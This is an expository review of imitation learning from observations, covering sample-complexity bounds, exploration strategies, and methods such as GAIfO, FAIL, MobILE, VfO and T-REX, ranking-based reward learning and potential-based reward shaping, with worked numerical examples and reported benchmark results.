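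The example has a good state and a bad state. The expert follows the best policy, but chance moves it around so much that it spends only about $1/2 + \epsilon$ of its time in the good state, where $\epsilon$ is small. The learner has to work out from the record which state the expert prefers. Like finding which way a nearly fair coin is biased, this takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. Practice cannot replace these samples, because without a reward the learner has no other evidence about which state is good.

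A learner that sees the expert's actions can ignore the question. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner can copy it from one example of each of the two states. In larger problems, the learner makes mistakes mainly in states missing from the demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as $1/\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring other factors, it needs 100 samples, while a learner that doesn't see the actions needs 10,000.

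This advantage depends on the expert being consistent. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists earlier lower bounds for imitation, including one of order $1/\epsilon^2$ for experts that choose their actions partly at random. People rarely do a task exactly the same way twice, so with human experts the missing actions may not change this rate. Moulin and colleagues also assume that the record consists of separate states in no particular order. An ordered record can contain much more information, and in the tree a single ordered run was enough.

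A learner from observations has to practise. A learner that sees actions can choose to, and practice can reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. MB-TAIL, one of the earlier methods whose guarantees Moulin and colleagues compare, uses both demonstrations and trials. The number of demonstrations in its guarantee grows with the length of the task as $H^{3/2}$, compared with $H^2$ for behaviour cloning, which is a tenfold reduction for a task of 100 steps. But the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to $A$, as it does for a learner from observations.

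### Does the learner have to plan its exploration?

Kidambi and colleagues conclude that near-optimal regret requires systematic exploration, in which the learner deliberately tries actions whose results are still uncertain. A learner that explores at random also learns, but its regret is not near-optimal.

Consider a learner that tries actions at random for $n$ trials and then sticks with the one that looks best. The random trials cost up to about $n$ in regret. Each action has had $n/A$ tries, so the estimates are off by about $\sqrt{A/n}$, and the learner may lose that much on each of the remaining trials. The total is roughly

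$$n + T\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}.$$

The two terms balance when $n$ is about $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. A learner that plans its exploration stops trying an action once the results show that action is unlikely to be the best, so its regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, regret after a million trials is 10,000 with random exploration and 1,000 with planned exploration. The average loss per trial is 0.01 or 0.001 respectively, and both averages keep shrinking towards zero.

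Regret also counts every mistake the learner makes while it practises, which makes sense for a robot that can damage itself or its surroundings. In a simulator, often only the final policy matters, and then random exploration looks much better. For a single noisy choice among $A$ actions, about $A/\epsilon^2$ trials spread evenly over the actions are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, to find an action within about $\epsilon$ of the best. No method can do much better in the worst case.

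Longer tasks are harder for a learner that acts at random throughout. In the tree with ten levels, it reaches the expert's leaf only once in 512 attempts on average. It does much better if it repeats the moves that have already matched the expert's states and acts at random only at the next step. Sun and colleagues' algorithm, FAIL, similarly works through the task one step at a time, building on the steps it has already solved and trying actions uniformly at random at the next. Under certain assumptions, the number of trials it needs grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

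What it cannot do is skip the trials. Moulin and colleagues proved this for the final policy, using another example with a good and a bad state. This time the learner has unlimited expert data and knows exactly which state is good, but it doesn't know which action will take it there or keep it there. To end up within $\epsilon$ of the expert, any method needs a number of trials of at least order

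$$\frac{d H^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features that describe the environment, and $H$ is the effective length of the task, about 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. A learner that sees the expert's actions can learn without any trials, but one that sees only observations cannot.

The $H^2$ mostly reflects the scale of the scores rather than a penalty for long tasks. If each step earns at most 1 point, the largest possible return is about $H$. If the permitted loss is a fraction $\rho$ of that maximum, then $\epsilon = \rho H$ and the bound becomes $d/\rho^2$, which is the same for long and short tasks. For a loss of 1% and ten features, this is 100,000 trials, up to a constant factor.

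Moulin and colleagues' own algorithm has a guarantee of order $d^3H^{4.5}/\epsilon^2$. This matches the bound in $\epsilon$ but is larger by a factor of $d^2H^{2.5}$, which is ten million for ten features and an effective length of 100 steps. The theory therefore gives a good idea of how the amount of trial and error grows with the desired precision, but a very poor idea of how it grows with the length of the task.

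## How can a learner search with only the expert's observations to guide it?

A rabbit on a grid can tell exactly when it has reached the expert's next state. A robot will almost never match a recorded state exactly, because its joint angles are continuous. It needs a score for how close its behaviour is to the expert's and a way to choose what to try next. Many methods concentrate on the score and choose what to try largely at random.

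### A discriminator in place of a reward

In GAIfO, Torabi and colleagues get the score from a discriminator that looks at pairs of successive states. The method repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and stores the pairs $(s, s')$ that result.
2. Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ so that its output moves towards 0 for the expert's pairs and towards 1 for the learner's.
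3. The learner improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D(s,s')$ as the reward.

Burnwal and colleagues derive what a fully trained discriminator computes in GAIL. The same argument for pairs of states gives

$$D(s,s') = \frac{d^\pi(s,s')}{d^\pi(s,s') + d^E(s,s')}.$$

Suppose the step from A to B makes up 30% of the expert's pairs and 10% of the learner's. Then $D$ is 0.25 and the reward for that step is about 1.39. As the learner takes the step more often, the reward falls, reaching 0.69 when the learner and the expert take it equally often. A step that only the learner takes has a $D$ of 1 and a reward of 0.

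This reward gives no bonus for trying something new. The learner does something unusual only when its policy happens to pick an unlikely action. If that action produces a pair that looks like the expert's, the next update makes the action more likely. GAIL has an optional term that rewards a policy for staying random, but Torabi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. They point out that GAIL's inventors gave it zero weight in more than 80% of their successful experiments.

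Random variation was enough for the simulated pendulums and legged robots that Torabi and colleagues tested. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which saw the expert's actions, and usually much better than BCO. The researchers suspect that on Hopper and a two-legged walker, BCO's clone strayed from the expert early and never got as far as hopping or walking. GAIfO's learner trains with its own policy, so it gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

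In another version of the experiment, the learner saw only images and the expert's record contained only images. GAIfO fell short of the expert but did about as well as a reinforcement learner that saw images and received the true reward, so the use of images probably explains most of the shortfall.

GAIfO needs many trials, which *DEALIO* (2021) identifies as a weakness of the method. GAIfO can update its policy only with data from the current policy, so the learner has to collect a new batch for each update. Off-policy methods need fewer trials because they reuse old transitions. If their discriminator also trains on those transitions, it compares the expert with a mixture of the learner's past policies, and the reward can lag behind the learner's current behavior. Reusing data does not by itself change how the learner explores.

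*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) keeps GAIfO's reward but uses the robot's own experience to estimate which of the expert's transitions the robot could make, then weights the discriminator's training by those estimates. Takahashi and colleagues made a similar check before cloning.

### Solving the task one step at a time

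FAIL organises the search more deliberately. Sun and colleagues have the learner find a separate policy for each time step, in order. For step $h$ it does the following:

1. It goes back to the start and follows the policies it has already learnt until it reaches step $h$.
2. It takes one action uniformly at random, records the state it reaches, and repeats this many times.
3. It chooses a policy for step $h$ that makes its states at step $h+1$ resemble the expert's states at step $h+1$.
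4. It fixes that policy and moves on to the next step.

The third part trains a policy against a discriminator $f$, which assigns a number to each state. Each round of training picks the $f$ whose average differs most between the learner's states and the expert's, then changes the policy to shrink that difference.

The contest needs no new practice, because the data from random actions can be reweighted to fit any candidate policy. With $K$ actions, each recorded state gets the weight $K\,\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded action. If there are five actions, a state counts three times when that probability is 0.6 and half when it is 0.1. The weighted states represent the states the candidate would have reached, so Sun and colleagues could run 1,000 rounds on the same data.

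Their guarantee is for tasks with a cost of at most 1 at the very end. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by no more than about

$$H^2\epsilon + H^2\epsilon_{\text{be}}$$

after a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{HK}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and discriminators at each step. The number of possible states does not appear, which matters when the states are images.

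The first term comes from small matching errors that build up from step to step. To keep it at 0.1 in a task of ten steps, $\epsilon$ has to be 0.001. For a task of $H$ steps, keeping the term fixed means shrinking $\epsilon$ in proportion to $1/H^2$, and the number of trajectories then grows as $H^5$. Doubling the length of the task therefore requires 32 times as many trajectories. This growth is far slower than that of a search that doubles with every extra step, but it is still steep.

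More practice does not remove the second term, $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$, which is called the *inherent Bellman error*. Averaging a step $h+1$ discriminator over the states the expert would reach next from each state gives a new function for step $h$. The discriminators for step $h$ need to include something close to this function, and $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ measures how far they fall short. If they don't include one, the learner can reach states that pass for the expert's at step $h$ but lead somewhere else later.

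Sun and colleagues give conditions under which the error disappears. If the dynamics and the expert's policy change smoothly from state to state, a suitable set of smooth discriminators is enough, but the number of trajectories in the guarantee can then grow exponentially with the dimension of the state space. The error also disappears if the learner can ask the expert to take over for a single step from the learner's current state, and watch the result without seeing the action. The bound on the extra cost then improves to $H\epsilon$.

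Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with a version of GAIL whose discriminator saw single states without actions. The learner had 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations and a million training samples. On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target in 50 steps, FAIL did better with every number of demonstrations. It also did clearly better on two tasks that gave credit only for reaching the target, a version of Reacher and a task with a simulated Fetch robot. On Swimmer, which lasts 100 steps, GAIL did better in some settings.

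The rabbit shows why average visitation can be a poor guide when only the end counts. Suppose the expert waits for a step and then goes to the carrot:

$$A,\ B,\ B,\ D.$$

A learner that goes to the carrot too early and walks away again produces

$$A,\ B,\ D,\ B.$$

The learner and the expert visit each state equally often on average, as did the rabbits running laps in opposite directions, but the learner does not finish at the carrot. FAIL detects the mistake because it compares the learner's third state with the expert's third, and the fourth with the fourth. GAIfO would detect it too, because only the learner goes from D to B. The version of GAIL in the experiment could not, so FAIL's advantage over GAIfO on such tasks may be smaller than its advantage over that version of GAIL.

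FAIL performs worse on longer tasks because every step needs its own policy and its own data. To collect one random action at step $h$, the learner has to take all the steps before it. If each attempt stops right after the random action, a million steps of practice give about 800 random actions per time step in a 50-step task, but only about 200 in a 100-step task. GAIL trains one policy for the whole task and can use all its data to train it.

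### Paying the learner to find out

FAIL's random actions also take no account of what the learner already knows. Kidambi and colleagues designed MobILE to practise where its knowledge is poor. Each round has four parts:

1. The learner runs its policy in the real environment and adds the new transitions to a store that holds all the earlier ones.
2. It fits two forward models to the store, starting from different random parameters.
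3. It measures how much the two models disagree about the result of each action, and turns this into an exploration bonus, $b(s,a)$.
4. It searches for a better policy inside the learned model, which costs no real trials.

Where the store contains many similar transitions, both models have had to fit them and so make much the same prediction. Elsewhere their predictions depend more on their starting parameters, and they drift apart. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the distance between the two predictions and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest such distance in the store. The bonus is

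$$b(s,a) = \lambda \min\!\left(\frac{\delta(s,a)}{\delta_{\max}},\,1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its weight. More than two models brought little or no improvement.

The new policy is the solution of

$$\min_\pi \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi,\ \text{model}}\big[f(s) - b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\big[f(s)\big].$$

The discriminator $f$ works as a penalty, high in states that the learner visits more than the expert does. Subtracting the bonus weakens the penalty where the learner is ignorant. Some invented values illustrate the effect:

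| State and action | Penalty $f$ | Bonus $b$ | Net cost $f-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the expert's path, well known | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Off the path, well known | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Off the path, unfamiliar | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For the moment, the unfamiliar state's net cost is no higher than that of a state on the expert's path, so the learner has no reason to avoid it. After some visits, the models' predictions agree more closely and the bonus drops to, say, 0.05. The net cost is then 0.55, and the learner stays away unless it has found that the state leads back to the expert's path. The bonus also depends on the action, so it can make the learner try a new action in a familiar state.

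In the theory, the bonus is large enough to cover any effect of the model's errors, so a policy's calculated cost is never higher than its true cost. The learner therefore never rejects a good policy just because its model is bad. If the chosen policy turns out worse than calculated, it has led the learner to places where the model was uncertain, and the new data improve the next model. This principle is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

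For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, after $T$ rounds and with $N$ expert states, the best policy the learner has tried exceeds the expert's expected cost by at most about

$$\frac{H^3 S\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{N}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is what the learner still loses because it hasn't practised enough, and four times as many rounds halve it. The second comes from having only a sample of the expert's states. No amount of practice reduces it, but four times as many expert states halve it.

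This guarantee suggests that more rounds help, but it is nearly useless for planning an experiment. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the first term is $200{,}000/\sqrt{T}$. The total cost in such a task can't exceed 10, so the formula gives no useful limit until the learner has completed 400 million rounds.

Moulin and colleagues also use exploration bonuses, but bonuses for barely explored actions can be so large that the learner's estimates of future reward grow without limit. Their algorithm therefore adds an imaginary state, "heaven", where the learner would collect the maximum reward forever. The less data the learner has on an action, the higher the probability the algorithm gives it of leading to heaven. Because heaven has a fixed value, the estimates stay bounded but are still high for unfamiliar actions.

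### Did the bonus help in practice?

Kidambi and colleagues tested MobILE on five simulated tasks. It matched or beat behaviour cloning and GAIL, which both use the expert's actions. With the same amount of practice, it also beat GAIfO, BCO and, where the actions were discrete, ILPO. For this comparison, they used the best policy from each of five runs per method.

They then varied the number of expert trajectories. In this table the expert scores 1, the second figure is the standard deviation, and the number of trajectories is in brackets.

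| Task | Fewer trajectories | More trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.07 ± 0.15 (5) | 1.14 ± 0 (10) |
| Reacher | 1.01 ± 0.05 (10) | 0.997 ± 0.055 (20) |
| Swimmer | 1.54 ± 1.1 (10) | 1.25 ± 0.15 (40) |
| Hopper | 1.11 ± 0.064 (10) | 1.16 ± 0.03 (40) |
| Walker2d | 0.975 ± 0.12 (10) | 0.94 ± 0.038 (50) |

The average scores were already close to or above the expert's with the smaller sets. More trajectories mostly made the scores more consistent, especially on Swimmer, where they had varied widely with ten trajectories.

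MobILE's lead over GAIfO doesn't prove that the bonus works, because MobILE also keeps all its old data and rehearses inside a model, and either could explain much of the difference. A better test is to remove the bonus from MobILE. Without it, the learner either needed more practice to match the expert or never matched it, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the learner exploring only through the noise in its actions. This is good evidence that deliberate exploration helps, at least when the learner has a model to rehearse in.

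A bonus can also raise a learner's score without making it better at imitating the expert. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines three rewards in a method called ILDE: one for resembling the expert, one for visiting unfamiliar states, and a curiosity reward for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. ILDE uses the expert's actions, but the same could happen when learning from observations. On six Atari games, given a tenth of the recording of a single life as its demonstration, ILDE averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. It still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score without the reward for resembling the expert, but only 0.64 times without the curiosity reward.

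So most of the success came from seeking novelty, which also earns points in many games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The gains were smaller on simulated robots. ILDE scored 998 on Walker2d, against 879 for a method with only the imitation reward, and both scores varied by hundreds of points between runs. MobILE's bonus fades as its models improve, but ILDE's curiosity model learns only from the demonstrations before training starts, so it keeps rewarding the learner for departing from the demonstrations.

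### Easier starts and nearer goals

A learner with a simulator may be able to shorten its search by starting partway through the expert's record. In the tree with ten levels, random choices from the root reach the expert's leaf once in 512 attempts on average. From the expert's ninth state, they reach it half the time. The learner can learn that last choice first, then start from the eighth state, and continue backward to the root.

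Sun and colleagues rule out such restarts because a robot that only watches an expert usually cannot start from the expert's position. Starting a real robot in mid-stride would be hard, and a simulator can do it only if the record contains the complete state, including speeds.

Another remedy changes how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose the expert picks up a cup and carries it to a shelf. A learner that can't yet grip the cup can still earn reward for having its hand in the right place by moving it empty to the shelf. That reward can draw it away from learning to grip. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) starts training with a low discount factor and raises it as the learner masters the early part of the task. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value with a factor of 0.9 and about 61% with 0.99, so the shelf hardly matters until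 the factor rises. Like FAIL, this method makes the learner work on the beginning of the task first, but it can use a single policy.

### Using stored data instead of live trials

A learner may not have to explore from scratch if a robot's actions and their results have already been recorded. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) combines expert trajectories that record only states with background trajectories that also record actions. Its method, VfO, learns a value $v(s)$ for each state, which estimates future reward. In the simplest version, every expert transition has a reward of 1 and every background transition has a reward of 0, so states from which the learner can reach the expert's path get high values. Estimating $v$ doesn't require actions, so VfO can learn it from the expert data as well.

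VfO then clones the background actions, but gives more weight to those that led somewhere better. The weight is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\lambda$ here sets how selective the cloning is. Take a background step from a state worth 2, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. An action that led to a state worth 3 gets a weight of about 4.1, and one that led to another state worth 2 gets about 0.7. The learner therefore copies the first about six times as strongly.

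On simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, VfO performed almost as well as a similar method that had the true rewards. All methods did poorly on Hopper. Bloesch and colleagues generated the background data by running policies cloned from between one and 1,000 expert demonstrations, so the expert's actions influenced that data even though VfO never saw them.

An older kind of test gives the learner even more help. It mixes the expert's own trajectories, including the actions, with random ones, and doesn't tell the learner which are which. DILO, a rival method, reached the expert's level in most of these tests when 200 of the 1,000 background trajectories were the expert's. Bloesch and colleagues observe that the task is then mainly to separate the good trajectories from the bad. Success in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a learner can discover the right actions itself.

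Their last experiment is closer to that problem. The learner trained on stored data, collected 1,000 new episodes with the resulting policy, and trained on those, repeating this for 20 rounds. VfO improved on all four walking and running robots, where it performed about as well as the method with true rewards, and on two of three robot-arm tasks. On Hopper it levelled off at a return between 1,500 and 2,000, while on the other three robots it was still improving at the end. Bloesch and colleagues deliberately started with data from policies that were poor but not useless, because the signal is too weak when performance is near zero.

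*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a learner without the expert's actions. It argues that a learner cannot improve on a flawed expert without a true reward or some other correction.

### When every attempt looks equally wrong

A weak signal at the start is a problem for all these methods. With a perfect discriminator, GAIfO gives a reward of 0 to every transition the expert never makes. A hand that just misses the cup gets the same reward as a hand on the wrong side of the room. If every attempt in a batch gets the same reward, the rewards give no direction for updating the policy.

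An accurate discriminator makes this worse. The cup soon leaves the table in the expert's record but stays there in the learner's attempts, so the cup's position alone is enough to distinguish them. The discriminator's output then need not depend on whether the learner's fingers are getting closer to the handle, which is the information the learner most needs.

With limited data, a discriminator can fail to give the learner a useful signal, even if the learner already behaves like the expert. Sun and colleagues prove this for discriminators that can be any function. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely states, and the learner and the expert each supply a sample of 1,000. The chance that the two samples share any state is about one in a million. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly, whether the learner's policy is identical to the expert's or much worse.

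Smoother discriminators help, because they also give credit for being near an expert state. FAIL and MobILE both use a comparison in which this credit falls with distance $x$ as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The credit is 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$, about 0.000004 at $5\sigma$, and about 0.00000002 at $6\sigma$, so moving closer from $6\sigma$ to $5\sigma$ barely changes the score. A larger $\sigma$ extends the score's range but makes it less sensitive to small differences near the expert's states, where precision matters. Even a long-range score may mislead, since a hand can be close to the expert's position without gripping the cup.

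FAIL partly avoids the problem by starting where the expert starts and matching each step before it attempts the next. But if it fails to match one step, it begins the next from the wrong states. MobILE's bonus keeps the learner exploring when the discriminator's signal is flat, but it measures only how uncertain the learner's models are. If two unfamiliar states have the same penalty, the bonus favors the one the models disagree about more, even if the other is much closer to the expert's path.

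## What does a ranking tell the learner that expert observations do not?

Expert observations show what success looks like, but they do not rank failures. A person who watches two failed attempts to pick up a cup can easily say which came closer. That judgement is a ranking, and it can cover states the expert never visits. Sikchi and colleagues point out that enough rankings can put all trajectories in order, which even unlimited expert data cannot do.

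### What the expert leaves open

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use a choice among three actions to prove that a ranking can rule out a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Action $a$ leads to the best state, $b$ to a terrible one and $c$ to a mediocre one. The expert always chooses $a$. A reward of 1 for the best state and 0 for the other two explains this choice perfectly, but it treats $b$ and $c$ as equally bad. If someone adds that $c$ is better than $b$, that reward no longer fits.

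The difference is harmless as long as $a$ works. If the environment changes and $a$ starts leading to the terrible state, a learner with the old reward has no reason to switch to $c$. In a longer task, the ranking of the failures matters even if the environment stays the same, because a mediocre state may be on the way to a good one.

The same paper works out how much rankings narrow down the possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the hand's distance from the cup and its speed. Let $w$ be the weights and $\Phi_i$ the feature totals along trajectory $i$. If trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$, then

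$$w\cdot(\Phi_j-\Phi_i)>0,$$

which rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane. Knowing the best policy also gives comparisons of this kind, but only between that policy and each of the others. A complete ranking adds the comparisons among the others, so it leaves the same set of possible weights or a smaller one. If each comparison rules out half of the wrong weights that remain, seven comparisons remove more than 99% of them.

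Real rankings will do worse because nobody can pick comparisons at random from all possible trajectories, and a comparison that already follows from earlier ones rules out nothing. The percentage of volume removed also overstates the progress when there are many weights. With 1,000 weights, the set of candidates can lose 99% of its volume and still be 99.5% as wide in every direction. Some ambiguity may never go away, since *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the same comparisons equally well even with infinite data.

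### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to turn rankings into a reward is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards along trajectory $\tau$. The model gives the probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ as

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the first trajectory is better is $20.1/(20.1+2.7)$, or about 0.88. The loss for a ranked pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the given ranking. The loss is about 0.13 if the first trajectory is ranked higher and 2.13 if the second is. Training adjusts the reward to reduce the total loss over all ranked pairs, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

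Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Adding the same amount to every state's reward therefore doesn't change the loss when the trajectories are equally long. But it can change the policy a lot if an attempt can end early. With a large enough positive amount, the learner does best by prolonging the attempt, and with a large enough negative one, by ending it quickly.

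### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied this model to recordings without actions. Its method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), starts with imperfect attempts ranked from worst to best and does not need an expert.

1. It picks two of the trajectories at random and cuts a snippet of the same length from each.
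2. It labels the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and fits a neural network, which gives each state a reward, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. It fixes the reward and trains a policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, but they contain a huge number of snippet pairs. Some of the labels on these snippet pairs are wrong, because a bad attempt can include a good stretch. In video games, T-REX starts the better game's snippet no earlier than the worse game's, to avoid comparing the slow start of a good game with the later progress of a bad one.

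The first tests used three simulated robots that had to move forward as far as they could without falling. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learner at successive points in its training. Brown and colleagues ranked them by their true returns and kept only the worst 9 to 40. The policy was trained on the fitted reward plus a standard penalty for large joint torques. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward. The table gives the distance travelled, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

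| Robot | Best demonstration | BCO | GAIL | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (9) | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah (12) | 45.0 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah (24) | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper (9) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper (12) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper (18) | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
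| Ant (12) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant (40) | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in every case except the second Ant test. On Hopper it nearly matched a learner with the true reward, which reached a distance of 15.9. On Ant it fell far short of the learner with the true reward, which reached 182. BCO and GAIL try to copy the demonstrations, so bad ones put them at a disadvantage, even though GAIL also saw the actions. T-REX had the ranking as extra information.

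For the last column, Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by when the improving learner had produced them, counting later ones as better, instead of using the true returns. T-REX still beat both BCO and GAIL in six of the eight tests, as it had with the true ranking. They also randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking on Hopper with nine demonstrations, and performance stayed good until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

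The second set of tests used eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations for each. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so it could not read them off the screen. They then repeated the tests with rankings from online workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better one. Each pair got six votes, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear winner. T-REX's scores are for the best of three training runs.

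| Game | Best demonstration | BCO | GAIL | T-REX, true ranking | Human labels that were correct | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 356 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 0.3 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 0.3 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −21 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 0 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
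| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 0 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 370 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with human labels. Label accuracy predicted the result poorly. T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 63% of the labels correct, but failed on Hero even with a perfect ranking.

A high score does not prove that the fitted reward was right. In Q\*bert, the reward predicted scores poorly for games that went better than the demonstrations. The policy did well because it found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

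Brown and colleagues also ranked games played by human novices. T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it lost at Ms Pacman and scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Hero, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge all involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims at once.

### The learner still has to find the actions

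T-REX fits its reward from ranked recordings alone, without running any trials. A ranking of observations doesn't reveal which actions produced them, so the learner must then find those actions through trials, which took 50 million frames per game in the Atari tests.

Rankings can change how early an attempt earns reward. If they put a firm grip above a near miss and a near miss above a wide miss, the fitted reward can rise as the hand gets closer to the cup. A random action that brings the hand a centimetre closer then earns slightly more than one that doesn't, and the next update makes it more likely.

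A reward fitted to rankings helps only if it rises along a route the learner can follow. In the noisy choice among many actions, there is no partial progress to reward. The score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge is hard to interpret for a related reason. The fitted reward may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or it may have been fine but the learner never found the actions that would have earned it.

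*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) gives cleaner evidence of a speed-up. In its tests, the learner received the true reward only every 20 steps, as the sum over those steps. The method, SORS, ranks the learner's own attempts by their total reward, uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward for each step to that ranking, and trains the policy on the fitted reward. It updates the ranking and the fitted reward as new attempts come in. On all six simulated robots, SORS learned faster than the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the delayed reward. On five of them, it did about as well as that algorithm trained on the true reward at every step.

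SORS had no information that the slower learner lacked, so the gain must come from how it used the rankings. But it had a correct ranking of every attempt it made. T-REX has only a dozen recordings that someone ranked before training began, and these may provide little information about the states its policy reaches. A delay of 20 steps is also a much milder problem than never reaching the cup.

### Easing the path or changing the goal

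*Reward shaping* means changing a reward to make learning faster, but it can go wrong. Suppose the rabbit earns a point for every step towards the carrot and loses nothing for stepping away. It can then walk back and forth between A and B forever, collecting points without eating. Klassen (2016) describes the same mistake in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress but not penalised for retreat, so it rode in circles.

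The cure is to charge for every step back what a step forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. In a task that goes on indefinitely, the discounted additions cancel from one step to the next and leave a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the learner does, so the best policy stays the best. A potential that rises towards the carrot makes the route easier to find and cannot make pacing back and forth worthwhile. Ng and colleagues also proved that an addition of any other form can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

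A reward fitted to rankings carries no such guarantee. T-REX has no true reward to add a potential to, so the learner optimizes only the fitted function, including its mistakes. Memarian and colleagues proved a weaker result, that two rewards have the same best policies if they put all possible trajectories in the same order and the environment is deterministic. A ranking of twelve trajectories gives the order of only 66 pairs, and the order of the rest depends on how the network generalizes.

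The result can fail when outcomes depend on chance, even if the fitted reward ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 5, and another leads to 0 or 9 equally often. The first is better, because the second averages only 4.5. A fitted reward that assigns 0, 5 and 20 to the returns 0, 5 and 9 keeps their order, but makes the second action look better, with an average of 10 against 5. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet their theorem's conditions.

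There is an ideal case in which rankings would produce exactly the right shaping. The Bradley–Terry model, as T-REX uses it, assumes that people compare total rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers this a poor description of human preferences and asks what happens if people instead prefer the attempt with fewer avoidable losses. Training then recovers the *optimal advantage*, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In a deterministic environment this equals

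$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V(s)$ is the best return the learner could get from $s$. That is the true reward with $V$ as the potential. If the fit were free of errors, it would leave the goal unchanged and penalise every mistake at the moment it happened. With a limited set of rankings, nobody can count on a fit that good.

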